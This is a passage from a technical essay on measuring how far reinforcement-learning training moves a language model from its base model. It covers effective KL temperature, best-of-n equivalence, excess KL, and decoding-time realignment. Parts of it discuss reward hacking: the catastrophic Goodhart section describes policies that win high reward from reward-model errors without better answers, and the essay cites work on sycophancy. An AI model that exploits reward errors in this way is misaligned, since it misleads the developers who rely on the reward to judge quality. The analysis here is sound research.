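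For the same reason, the effective sample sizes in the table are larger than the theory predicts. The pool is missing the rare responses that should have dominated the weights, so the remaining weights are too even. A large effective sample size is therefore weak evidence that the pool is large enough. Repeating the search with half the pool is a better check. If λ changes noticeably, the full pool is probably too small as well.

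Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) prove in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* that the expected KL of a pool is always less than the true KL plus log 2 (0.69 nats), whatever the pool size. Their numerical search suggests that the largest possible excess is closer to 0.15 nats. There is no similar bound on how far the pool's KL can fall below the true KL. Using a small pool therefore tends to overestimate λ and underestimate β_eff.

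*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that accurate reweighting takes about exp(KL) samples, with a fairly sharp cut-off on a logarithmic scale. For a KL of 8 nats, that is about 2,981 samples. The pool of 8,192 samples exceeds this threshold but still nearly doubles λ, so the threshold is better treated as a minimum. *Beyond exponential tilting* restates the theorem and shows that part of its error bound shrinks as N^(−1/4), so reducing that part tenfold takes 10,000 times as many samples.

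With 0/1 rewards, if the pool contains no correct response to a prompt, its KL for that prompt is zero at every λ. The true limit would be 13.8 nats if the base model succeeded once in a million attempts. Hard prompts like this lower the pool's average KL, so the search again raises λ.

A larger pool is one remedy. Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, points out another: keep the number of samples and shorten the distance, by passing through intermediate distributions. The trained model can often serve this purpose because it is already near the tilted policy. If ℓ is the log-ratio of a whole response sampled from the trained model, then

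E_π[exp(λr − ℓ)] = E_π0[exp(λr)] = exp(A(λ))

Averaging exp(λr − ℓ) over the trained model's responses therefore estimates exp(A(λ)). Using the same quantities as weights gives an estimate of A′(λ), and the two estimates together give an estimate of KL(λ). If the trained model were exactly the tilted policy, all the weights would be equal at the correct λ, and a handful of responses would be enough. The method fails if the trained model has almost stopped producing some kind of response that the tilted policy would still produce.

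### Three other ways to estimate λ

The achieved KL isn't the only record of the tilt. Under the exact tilted policy, all four formulas below give the same λ:

| Estimate | How to find λ |
|---|---|
| KL match | Solve for the λ at which KL(λ), averaged over prompts, equals the achieved KL |
| Reward match | Solve for the λ at which A′(λ), averaged over prompts, equals the trained model's mean reward |
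| Response slope | Regress log-ratio on reward across responses to the same prompt |
| Checkpoint slope | Divide the change in KL between two checkpoints by the change in mean reward |

In the Gaussian example, a run on the tilted curve has a reward gain of 4, a response slope of 4, and a local reward–KL slope of 0.25 units per nat. On a real model, the estimates of effective temperature usually disagree, partly because training also changes the model in ways unrelated to reward.

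**Reward match.** This estimate can use the same pool, with the weighted mean reward Σ w_i r_i in place of the KL. For 0/1 rewards and a single prompt, λ is the change in the log-odds of success, so it also has a closed form. A model that improved from 20% to 68% success has λ = 0.75 + 1.39 = 2.14, so β_eff is 0.47, the value found earlier for the fixed point of Mroueh's recursion.

This estimate has a special status. Dymetman proves that among all tilted policies, the one with the same mean reward as a given policy π is also the closest to it, as measured by KL(π || π_λ). He also proves that when the means match,

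KL(π || π0) = KL(π || π_λ) + KL(π_λ || π0)

The first term on the right is the excess KL. It can't be negative, so if both matches are exact, the reward match can't give a larger λ than the KL match. Both results also hold when averaged over many prompts that share one λ. If "best matches" in the definition of effective temperature means closest in this KL, the reward match is the estimate to use.

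**Response slope.** The tilted policy's log-ratio, λr − log Z, has slope λ in the reward. Its intercept differs between prompts, so the regression first subtracts each prompt's mean from both quantities. Writing r̃ and ℓ̃ for the centred reward and log-ratio of a response,

λ = Σ r̃ℓ̃ / Σ r̃²

The sums run over all responses to all prompts. The pool does not need thousands of responses, but both the trained and base models have to score every one.

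*PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) uses a similar regression to predict the outcome of training on a new reward. It takes several models trained from the same base model on different rewards, and treats each model's log-ratio as the reward it learned, up to an unknown scale. A least-squares fit finds the weighted sum of log-ratios that best predicts the new reward. Adding this sum to the base model's log-probabilities gives the predicted policy.

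The estimate of β_eff depends on whether reward is regressed on log-ratio or log-ratio on reward. Hamidieh and colleagues regress reward on log-ratio. For a single model trained on that same reward, the slope would estimate β_eff directly, but any scatter around the line lowers the slope. If R² is the squared correlation between reward and log-ratio, this slope is R² times the β_eff obtained by regressing log-ratio on reward, so the two estimates differ by a factor of four when R² = 0.25.

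Their results also show why the scale has to be measured. For whole responses, multiplying a model's log-ratios by a factor γ is equivalent to replacing β with β/γ. For models trained with PPO on reward models, the predictions recovered 0.78 to 1.08 times the reward gain from actual training without adjusting γ. For models trained with GRPO or DPO on rewards computed from the text, the unadjusted predictions stayed too close to the base model. Those recipes discard the scale of the reward, so a model trained on a combination of rewards moved about as far from the base model as one trained on a single reward. With γ increased to compensate, the predictions recovered 0.83 to 1.00 times the gain. Most of these language-model experiments used a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and the authors haven't tested longer training or larger models.

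The choice of responses can also change the slope. If the relationship is curved, as it is with the k3 penalty, responses from the base model and from the trained model cover different parts of the curve. Hamidieh and colleagues sample from the base model when the trained models are close to it and from the trained models otherwise.

**Checkpoint slope.** The reward–KL curve of the tilted policies has slope 1/λ, so two neighbouring checkpoints on it give λ without base samples. Suppose one checkpoint of the Gaussian run had a KL of 6.5 nats and a reward gain of 3.61, and the final one has a KL of 8 nats and a gain of 4. The reward rose by 0.39 and the KL by 1.5 nats, so λ ≈ 1.5/0.39 ≈ 3.8. For Gaussian rewards, this estimate is exactly the average of the two checkpoints' λ values, which are about 3.6 and 4.

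This estimate takes the least work because it needs only a log of reward and KL, provided that the KL is for whole responses and from the original base model, but it is also the noisiest. With standard errors of 0.05 on the change in reward and 0.2 nats on the change in KL, λ is 3.8 ± 0.7. Using checkpoints that are further apart reduces the noise, but the slope then covers a longer stretch of training. The estimate also assumes that both checkpoints are on the curve of tilted policies. If a run gains KL without gaining reward, the formula gives an infinite λ even though the model has not become more strongly tilted towards reward.

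### Converting the distance to best-of-n

A λ of 4 means little to someone who doesn't know the reward's scale. "As selective as picking the best of n samples" is easier to interpret, and the usual conversion is

KL ≈ log n − (n−1)/n

For 8 nats, n is about 8,100. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is an upper bound on the KL. A distance of 8 nats therefore corresponds to at least about 8,100 samples, and possibly many more.

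The formula is accurate when the n samples are unlikely to contain duplicates and no two responses have the same reward. If no response has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n−1)δ nats. For n = 8,100, δ must be below about one in a billion to keep this bound under 0.13 nats. Long responses can easily meet that condition, but short answers often don't.

Ties cause larger errors. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The KL between best-of-n and this model can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula's estimate grows without limit as n increases. In general, the KL of best-of-n has the same upper limit as that of the tilted policy, −log P0(highest reward). On a prompt with 0/1 rewards and a 20% success rate, best-of-12 succeeds 93% of the time. Its true KL is 1.26 nats, but the formula gives 1.57.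 For 0/1 rewards, comparing success rates is simpler, since best-of-n succeeds with probability 1 − (1−p)^n, where p is the original model's success rate.

When the formula does hold, best-of-n stays close to the curve of tilted policies. For Gaussian rewards with σ = 1:

| n | KL (nats) | Gain from best-of-n | Gain from the tilted policy at the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
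| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 2.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 |
| 8,100 | 8.00 | 3.80 | 4.00 |

Yang and colleagues prove that if a policy stays within a KL budget and its mean reward is within ε of the optimum for that budget, it is at most λε nats from the optimal tilted policy. At n = 8,100, best-of-n's mean reward is 0.20 below the optimum and λ is 4, so best-of-n is at most 0.8 nats from the tilted policy.

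They also show that the two methods become equivalent as responses get longer, if n = exp(KL), each token is independent of the others, and the reward is a sum over tokens. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, extend the result to text in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. In their theorem, the divergence per token shrinks to zero, but the divergence over a whole response could still grow. They also identify the only reward distribution for which best-of-n and the tilted policy coincide exactly, which has an exponential lower tail and a fixed maximum and is in the last row of the earlier table of reward distributions.

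Soft best-of-n, a variant of best-of-n, follows the tilted policy more closely. It draws n base responses and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λr), the same weighting as in the pool search. Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) prove in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* that its divergence from the tilted policy shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For rewards between 0 and 1, their bound is sinh²(λ/2)/n nats, which is 13/n at λ = 4 but about 120 million/n at λ = 20. Phan and colleagues add that, at any finite n, soft best-of-n is never further from the base model than the exact tilted policy is.

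Best-of-Poisson samples a random number of responses, one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution, and picks the best. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) calculates that, for uniform rewards, its KL is within 0.007 nats of that of the tilted policy with the same mean reward. The paper argues that little is lost by assuming uniform rewards, because replacing each reward with its rank makes any distribution uniform. But a policy tilted by rank isn't the same as one tilted by the original reward, so the 0.007 figure doesn't apply to a β_eff in the original units.

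Even when best-of-n and the tilted policy have the same KL and nearly the same mean reward, they produce poor responses at very different rates. In his 2024 paper on alignment guarantees, Mroueh extends the best-of-n bound to other divergences. The bound for the forward KL is n − 1 − log n, which continuous rewards attain. For n = 8,100 that is about 8,090 nats, while the forward KL of the Gaussian tilted policy is 8 nats. The tilted policy still produces a typical base response about 1/3,000 as often as the base model does, while best-of-8,100 practically never does. The conversion would therefore greatly underestimate how often a trained model still gives mediocre or harmful answers.

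The conversion also assumes that the run used its KL as efficiently as best-of-n does, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that PPO needs much more KL than best-of-n to reach the same score. A run with a KL of 8 nats that raised reward by only 2.5 standard deviations is about as selective as best-of-100. Choosing n to match the reward gain keeps KL that didn't raise the reward from inflating the estimate.

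### An extrapolation to 10⁶–10⁸ samples

In *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n on a task where training produced large gains. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B using GRPO with no KL penalty to write code for vector images. The reward was based on how well the rendered image matched a text description.

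Chen and colleagues sampled images from checkpoints at several steps between 30 and 900, and plotted the best score among N samples for each checkpoint. Later checkpoints did better at every N tested, but their lead over the step-30 checkpoint shrank as N grew. The researchers fitted a straight line to each lead and extrapolated to the point where it would vanish, which was between 10⁶ and 10⁸ samples. Yue and colleagues had reported 100 to 1,000 for maths. Chen and colleagues conclude that matching the benefit of training would take about a million candidates.

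The best-of-n formula gives 12.8 nats for 10⁶ samples and 17.4 nats for 10⁸, but these aren't valid estimates of how far the model moved. The comparison starts from step 30 rather than from the base model. More importantly, both checkpoints get N samples at the crossing point, so N isn't the number of samples the step-30 checkpoint would need to match one sample from the trained model.

An exact tilt would never produce a crossing. Tilting makes every reward threshold at least as easy to exceed, so the best of N samples from a more strongly tilted policy has at least as high an expected score at every N. For Gaussian rewards, the lead would stay constant at the difference in λσ². The lead can shrink just because both checkpoints are approaching the highest possible score. But if the earlier checkpoint were ahead at large N, the later one wouldn't be a tilted version of it for that score.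 The extrapolation doesn't show which case applies, because the crossing is beyond the range of N that Chen and colleagues sampled.

A better way to express such a run as an effective n would be to take the mean score of single responses from the final model and find the n at which best-of-n from the original base model matches that score.

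## Testing whether one temperature describes the trained model

For almost any trained model, some tilted policy has the same mean reward, so matching rewards produces a value of β_eff even when that policy doesn't resemble the model. The excess KL measures how far apart the two are.

### Splitting the achieved KL

Dymetman's decomposition of the achieved KL has a short proof. The log-ratio of every response is the sum of two parts:

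log(π/π0) = log(π/π_λ) + log(π_λ/π0)

Average this equation over the trained model's responses. The left side becomes the achieved KL, and log(π/π_λ) becomes KL(π || π_λ). By the definition of the tilted policy, log(π_λ/π0) equals λr − A(λ), so its average depends on the trained model only through the mean reward. If λ matches the mean rewards, that average is λA′(λ) − A(λ), which is KL(π_λ || π0). Therefore

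KL(π || π0) = KL(π_λ || π0) + KL(π || π_λ)

KL(π_λ || π0) is the least KL that any policy needs to reach this mean reward, and the rest is the excess KL.

The excess KL limits how wrong a prediction can be. By Pinsker's inequality, the frequency of any behaviour in the trained model differs from its frequency in the tilted policy by at most √(excess/2). With an excess of 0.02 nats, no prediction is off by more than 10 percentage points. An excess of 19 nats gives practically no guarantee, because every response from the trained model could show a behaviour that the tilted policy produces once in 180 million responses.

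### A run from 20% to 80% success

Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and training raises the success rate on a prompt from 20% to 80%. The tilt that matches this is the change in log-odds:

λ = log(0.8/0.2) − log(0.2/0.8) = 2.77

so β_eff = 0.36. The tilted policy makes every correct response four times as likely and every wrong one a quarter as likely. Its KL is 0.8 log 4 − 0.2 log 4 = 0.83 nats.

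If the run's measured KL is 20 nats, about 19 of them are excess. No λ can match that KL, because even an infinite tilt is only log 5 = 1.61 nats from the base model. A search that tried to match the KL instead of the reward would keep increasing λ, and β_eff would approach zero.

For 0/1 rewards, the excess comes entirely from changes among the correct responses and among the wrong ones:

excess = 0.8 · KL(among correct responses) + 0.2 · KL(among wrong responses)

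*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that when every response from the trained model is correct, its KL from the base model is the sum of −log p and the KL between the two models' distributions over correct responses, where p is the base model's success rate.

A long response can easily accumulate an excess of 19 nats. If the base model is evenly split between two wordings at 28 points in a response, and the trained model always picks the same one at each point, the KL is 28 × ln 2 ≈ 19.4 nats. The answers could be just as good as before, and a reader might notice only that they had become repetitive.

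### Changes in style and length

The residual of a response is its log-ratio minus the value that the tilted policy predicts:

residual = log(π/π0) − λr + A(λ)

The difference between a response's actual and predicted log-ratios equals log(π/π_λ), so its average over the trained model's responses is the excess KL. In the example, the predicted log-ratio is 1.39 for a correct response and −1.39 for a wrong one. If one temperature describes the model, a plot of log-ratio against reward should have two tight clusters at those values. If the log-ratios average 20 instead, the plot shows which responses account for the excess.

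The next step is to regress the residuals, within each prompt, on features such as length, language, number of headings and use of stock phrases. The effect of length is hard to interpret, because a small drift on every token also gives longer responses larger residuals. A more direct test is to reweight the base sample to the fitted λ and compare its distribution of lengths with the trained model's. The KL between these two distributions is a lower bound on the excess. The same test works for any other feature. If lengths are roughly Gaussian, a shift of two standard deviations accounts for only 2 nats, so length alone is unlikely to explain an excess of 19 nats. Most of the excess is probably in the wording.

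Training on one task can also change a model's style on others. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training a 501-billion-parameter model partly on tasks that required it to ask a simulated user for missing information. Afterwards the model also asked unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. The developers reduced this habit by adding penalties to the conversation reward. Before that change, a tilt by the conversation reward alone might not have predicted the habit, because the incentive to ask questions came from other prompts.

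### Different tilts on different prompts

A run can follow the tilted form exactly on every prompt and still have excess KL if λ varies between prompts. Suppose the base model solves each of two prompts 20% of the time. Training raises the success rate to 95% on one prompt and has no effect on the other:

| | Success rates after training | λ | Average KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 95% and 20% | 4.33 and 0 | 0.67 |
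| Shared tilt with the same average reward | 57.5% and 57.5% | 1.69 on both | 0.34 |

The excess is 0.33 nats, and it disappears if each prompt has its own λ. In general, fitting λ separately for each prompt and recomputing the excess shows how much of it comes from unequal tilts. GRPO is likely to cause this misfit because its group normalisation gives each prompt a coefficient of β × σ.

Sampling error also spreads the estimates. With 64 responses from each model, a prompt whose success rate goes from 20% to 80% has a standard error of about 0.44 on λ. If the estimates for similar prompts vary much more than that, the tilts differ. When either model always or never solves a prompt, the estimate is infinite or undefined, so it's better to group prompts by their base success rate and fit one λ to each group.

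Averages over prompts can also mislead about what training rewarded. *Select and Improve* (2026) studies a small model that had learned more than one reasoning pattern before reinforcement learning. After training on datasets in which 50%, 75% or 90% of the problems were of one kind, the share of responses using the "forward" pattern closely matched the share of those problems. Training had matched each problem with its best pattern, though the average made the forward pattern seem to have become more common on every problem. A tilted policy can also match patterns to problems, because a pattern's reward differs between problems. But a prediction based on each pattern's average reward over all problems would miss this matching, so predictions should be made for each prompt and then averaged.

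### Concentration on a few correct answers

A tilt keeps equally rewarded responses in their original proportions, but training often doesn't. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward itself pushes a policy onto a few outcomes, and that a KL penalty only opposes that pressure. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that output diversity keeps declining during training without a KL penalty, and that a penalty preserves some diversity but lowers training accuracy.

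He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, provide the most direct evidence that training changes the proportions. They used GRPO with a KL coefficient of 0.02 to train DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a model that writes formal proofs. A proof earned a reward of 1 if the Lean proof checker accepted it and 0 otherwise. The training set had 9,600 theorems, with 32 attempts at each.

The researchers ranked the correct proofs of each theorem by their probability under the initial model, then checked which had become more likely after training. They used ranks because the probability ratios varied widely and had extreme outliers. An exact tilt would have raised the probability of every correct proof of a theorem by the same factor, but training usually made the most probable proofs more likely and almost never did so for the least probable ones.

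Part of that pattern may come from drift unrelated to reward. The average log-ratio of correct base responses is log(p/p_ref) minus the KL from the base model's correct responses to the trained model's, where p_ref and p are the success rates before and after training. Any change in the relative probabilities of correct responses therefore lowers the average. If rare proofs are also longer, they accumulate more drift because they have more tokens. Controlling for length would show how much of the pattern remains.

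A simpler test is to count the problems solved in at least one of N attempts. For 0/1 rewards, any positive tilt raises the success rate on every prompt where the base model sometimes succeeds, so the expected number solved cannot fall at any N. On 200 held-out theorems, the model trained by He et al. clearly beat the initial model for N up to 16 but did worse at large N. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a smaller reversal in a practical run, where first-attempt accuracy rose about two points but the share of problems solved within 64 attempts fell about three. Unless such a fall is noise, the success rate dropped on some prompts, so even a separate positive λ for each prompt can't describe the run.

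He et al. reduced the bias by rewarding correct proofs less when the current policy already found them likely. Taking extra gradient steps on each batch also helped. They explain that the likely proofs reach the clipping limit first, and later steps then act mainly on the rare ones. So although clipping can distort the tilted form when rewards differ, it may help restore that form among equally rewarded responses.

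### Predicting held-out strategies

Predicting something that played no part in fitting λ is a good overall test. The procedure is:

1. Fit λ to the mean reward on half of the prompts, without using any labels for strategies.
2. Label the strategy of each base response to the other prompts, and weight each response by exp(λr), normalised within its prompt. The weighted shares are the predictions.
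3. Label fresh responses from the trained model and compare.

In the earlier example, suppose that 10% of base responses use a certain strategy and that 60% of those are correct. This means 6% of all base responses use the strategy and are correct, and 4% use it and are wrong. After the tilt, its predicted share is

4 × 6% + ¼ × 4% = 25%

Among correct responses alone, the strategy's share should stay at 30%. If the trained model uses the strategy 60% of the time, reward explains the rise from 10% to 25% but not the further rise to 60%. The KL between a 60% share and a 25% share is 0.27 nats, so this strategy accounts for at least that much of the excess.

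*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that tilting makes a behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour is positively correlated with the weight exp(λr) among base responses (the paper writes β for λ). If a behaviour became more common despite a clear negative correlation with this weight, the tilt didn't cause the increase. The test has to use exp(λr) rather than reward itself because, when λ is large, a few very high rewards can outweigh a lower average.

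### Behaviour too rare in the base sample

Reweighting can't predict a behaviour that the base sample lacks. If none of n base responses shows a behaviour, its true frequency could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. With 8,192 responses, that is about 1 in 2,700. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) therefore proposes sampling more from the base model to see whether the behaviour appears.

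Training may also fail to find a rare behaviour that the tilted policy would use all the time. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on puzzles in which a familiar tool sometimes stops working. The models then had to learn by reinforcement when to switch to another tool. This reinforcement stage used GRPO-style groups, without a KL penalty or division by the standard deviation. The nine test rules each paired an obstacle with a tool.

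The theory predicts that every run will eventually learn to switch, because the optimum with no penalty is an infinite tilt towards reward. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch on none of the nine rules, 53 on all nine, and only 19 on some. When switching was very rare in the pretraining data, reinforcement learning reduced its already low probability by between a quarter and a half, whereas a positive tilt would have increased it.

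Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict which runs would succeed from the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt would switch and win. A group of N attempts adds 1 − (1 − q)^N to this number, where q is the probability that a single attempt switches and wins. Runs with about 10 expected groups had a 10% chance of learning to switch, those with 35 had an even chance, and those with 80 had a 90% chance. The rule also held when the researchers gave previously failed runs four or eight times the budget. Of 20 such runs, 15 learned to switch, and the predicted number was 15.1.

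It's worth calculating this count for any rare strategy before attributing a poor fit to the reward. If a strategy succeeds in one attempt in 10,000, a run needs about 22,000 groups of 16 to expect 35 successes. The figure of 35 is only a rough guide for large models, because the threshold changed with the learning rate, optimiser and model size, and the models tested had at most 85 million parameters.

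Some developers add the behaviour they want before reinforcement learning starts. Reflection AI wanted its model to decline questions it couldn't answer, but the model rarely did, so the company first fine-tuned it on examples, 66% of which were refusals to guess. The reference policy for this kind of recipe has to be the model after this fine-tuning, because the earlier model rarely gave the responses that reinforcement learning later reweighted.

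### Heavy-tailed rewards

The tilted policy does not exist if extreme rewards are common enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential. When rewards are heavy-tailed, the average of exp(λr) is infinite for every positive λ, so the tilted policy cannot be normalised.

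Kwa and colleagues prove that if the base model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high mean reward at an arbitrarily small KL. Their construction raises the probability of rewards above a threshold t to c/t, where c is a constant. This adds about c or more to the mean reward, and the KL shrinks to zero as t grows. For example, suppose one in a trillion base responses has a reward above 10,000. Raising that probability to one in 1,000 adds about 10 or more to the mean reward, for a KL of only 0.02 nats.

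Such rewards may be errors. If the true quality of responses is light-tailed but the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can gain unlimited reward with almost no KL divergence while its responses are no better on average than the base model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. They also prove that weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit. They acknowledge that errors probably aren't independent of quality in practice, and that training may not find the harmful policies even though they exist.

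They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model, Starling 7B-alpha, gave rewards that looked roughly normally distributed on 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. Results on random tokens were less clear. An adversarial search for high-reward text found only modest rewards, on text that the chat model would almost never write. Giving the best of these texts as 1% of responses would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the mean reward by less than 0.03. These reward models seem safe from this failure, though the tests can't rule out rarer extremes.

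Rewards of 0 or 1 can't have heavy tails, but an uncapped reward, such as the speed-up of a program, might. One test is the Hill estimator, which uses the highest rewards in a sample to estimate how slowly the tail shrinks. If the estimate settles at a positive value as the number of top rewards it uses changes, the tail looks heavy. Kwa and colleagues found no stable positive value for Starling's rewards on the chat model's responses.

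Another test is to repeat the fit with larger pools of base responses. If the rewards have a heavy tail, the λ that matches the mean reward keeps falling as the pool grows, and a few responses have much of the weight. The estimated excess KL can also be clearly negative, which means the pool is missing high-reward responses or one of the measurements is wrong.

### Evidence that on-policy training stays close

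On-policy training also tends to keep the KL down, so most runs may not end far from the tilted policy despite these causes. Shenfeld and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns from a fixed set of example answers. They trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. The reinforcement learning used 0/1 rewards and no KL penalty. At the same performance on the new task, it preserved much more of the models' earlier abilities than SFT did.

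To find out why, they tried two more methods on the chemistry questions. Training only on the model's own correct answers gave results like GRPO's, while an offline method that also learned from wrong answers gave results like SFT's. Both on-policy methods reached the same accuracy as the offline methods with a smaller KL, so the difference came from learning from the model's own samples.

A toy experiment comes closer to measuring excess KL. A small network labeled images of handwritten digits, and any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so each image had five equally good answers. The forward KL from the base model explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot another task, and the reverse KL explained 93%. In the language-model experiments, KL explained 71%.

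The researchers also trained the toy network by SFT on labels from an "oracle", the distribution closest to the base model among those that are always correct, which is the infinitely tilted policy. This network forgot less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. If KL determines forgetting, as the paper argues, reinforcement learning stayed closer to the base model than ordinary SFT did but didn't reach the minimum KL.

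The paper also gives a proof that policy-gradient training converges to the always-correct policy with the smallest KL. The proof treats every update as a complete fit to the model's own correct answers. If each response had its own adjustable probability, one such update would reach the infinite tilt immediately. A real gradient step goes only part of the way and raises common correct answers faster than rare ones. Later updates start from these changed proportions, and even complete fits wouldn't restore the original ones. This difference reconciles the theorem with Rad and colleagues' finding that one correct answer eventually takes over, and with He and colleagues' results.

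*RL's Razor* therefore gives a reason to expect less excess KL than SFT would produce, but not to assume the excess is near zero. PPO reaches a higher KL than best-of-n at the same score, which is evidence that the excess can be large. Shenfeld and colleagues didn't test frontier-scale models or training on stale samples, which is common in large runs.

### Two algorithms on the same frontier

Comparing two algorithms, KLQ and PPO, shows why reward and KL aren't enough to identify a policy. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* introduces KLQ, which trains the policy so that β times each token's log-ratio, plus a learned baseline, matches an estimate of future reward after penalties. This fits the linear relation between log-ratio and reward directly, whereas PPO follows a policy gradient.

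KLQ and PPO produced very similar curves of final reward against final KL across a range of coefficients, on both summarisation and dialogue. Two runs with the same reward and KL also have the same excess KL, because the KL of the matching tilted policy depends only on the reward. So KLQ's excess KL wasn't visibly lower than PPO's, even though KLQ is more closely linked to the theory.

However, GPT-4o mini preferred KLQ's responses to PPO's at every coefficient tested. This evidence is weak because each comparison used only 32 prompts. Two policies can be equally far from the tilted policy in different directions, and the reward may not capture differences that affect a judge's preference. Similar curves also can't show whether the two algorithms are close to the best possible trade-off or equally far below it. Comparing the curves with a reweighted base sample would show which.

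### Decoding-time realignment

The trained model can also be tested at other temperatures without more training. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, observe that all tilted policies for the same reward are rescaled versions of one another. If π is the optimum for a coefficient β, the optimum for β/κ is

π0 · (π/π0)^κ

after renormalising. (The paper writes λ for κ.) This multiplies every log-ratio by κ, so the tilt becomes κλ. Setting κ = 0 gives the base model, κ = 1 gives the trained model, and κ = 2 imitates training with half the coefficient. In practice, the method rescales each next-token distribution. At every step, it adds κ times the trained model's logits to (1 − κ) times the base model's, then samples from the result. Logits are the scores that a model turns into probabilities.

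For the run from 20% to 80% success, the theory predicts:

| κ | Tilt | Success rate | KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.39 | 50% | 0.22 |
| 1 | 2.77 | 80% | 0.83 |
| 2 | 5.55 | 98.5% | 1.51 |

If the measured success rates differ clearly from these, the log-ratio isn't proportional to reward. Matching success rates don't prove that it is, so the check needs the KL as well. Suppose the trained model also has 19 nats of drift unrelated to reward. Rescaling would still give a success rate of 50% at κ = 0.5, but the KL would be about 5 nats if the drift is roughly Gaussian.

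Liu and colleagues compared realigned models with models retrained at the corresponding coefficients. On summaries of Reddit posts, they started from a model trained at β = 0.1 and tested values of κ from 0.5 to 10, equivalent to coefficients from 0.2 to 0.01. A larger model, PaLM 2, judged responses to 1,000 prompts. The realigned and retrained models generally performed alike, even when κ was above 1. In other experiments, high values of κ produced incoherent text. The agreement suggests that the trained models' log-ratios scaled much as the theory predicts. It doesn't establish that either set of models had low excess KL, because models with similar win rates can word their responses very differently.

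Rescaling token by token also introduces an error, because it ignores how each choice affects the rescaling of later tokens. In the earlier example of a response that starts with A or B, the exact tilted policies at β = 0.1 and β = 0.2 both pick A 2.7% of the time, but rescaling the β = 0.1 policy token by token with κ = 0.5 gives 14%. A poor match may therefore come from the approximation rather than from the trained model. Weighting each sampled response by the product of the normalising constants across its tokens corrects the error, though the weights may vary too much to be useful on long responses.

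Generating with two models also doubles the compute. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) avoids this by training a single model to match the rescaled distribution. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses the same approximation during training. For each pair of responses, it estimates whether a slightly different β would separate the better one from the worse one more clearly, then adjusts β for that pair. This method outperformed most alternatives that use a fixed β. A model trained this way has no single nominal coefficient, so a fitted β_eff would at best be an average of the values used for different pairs.
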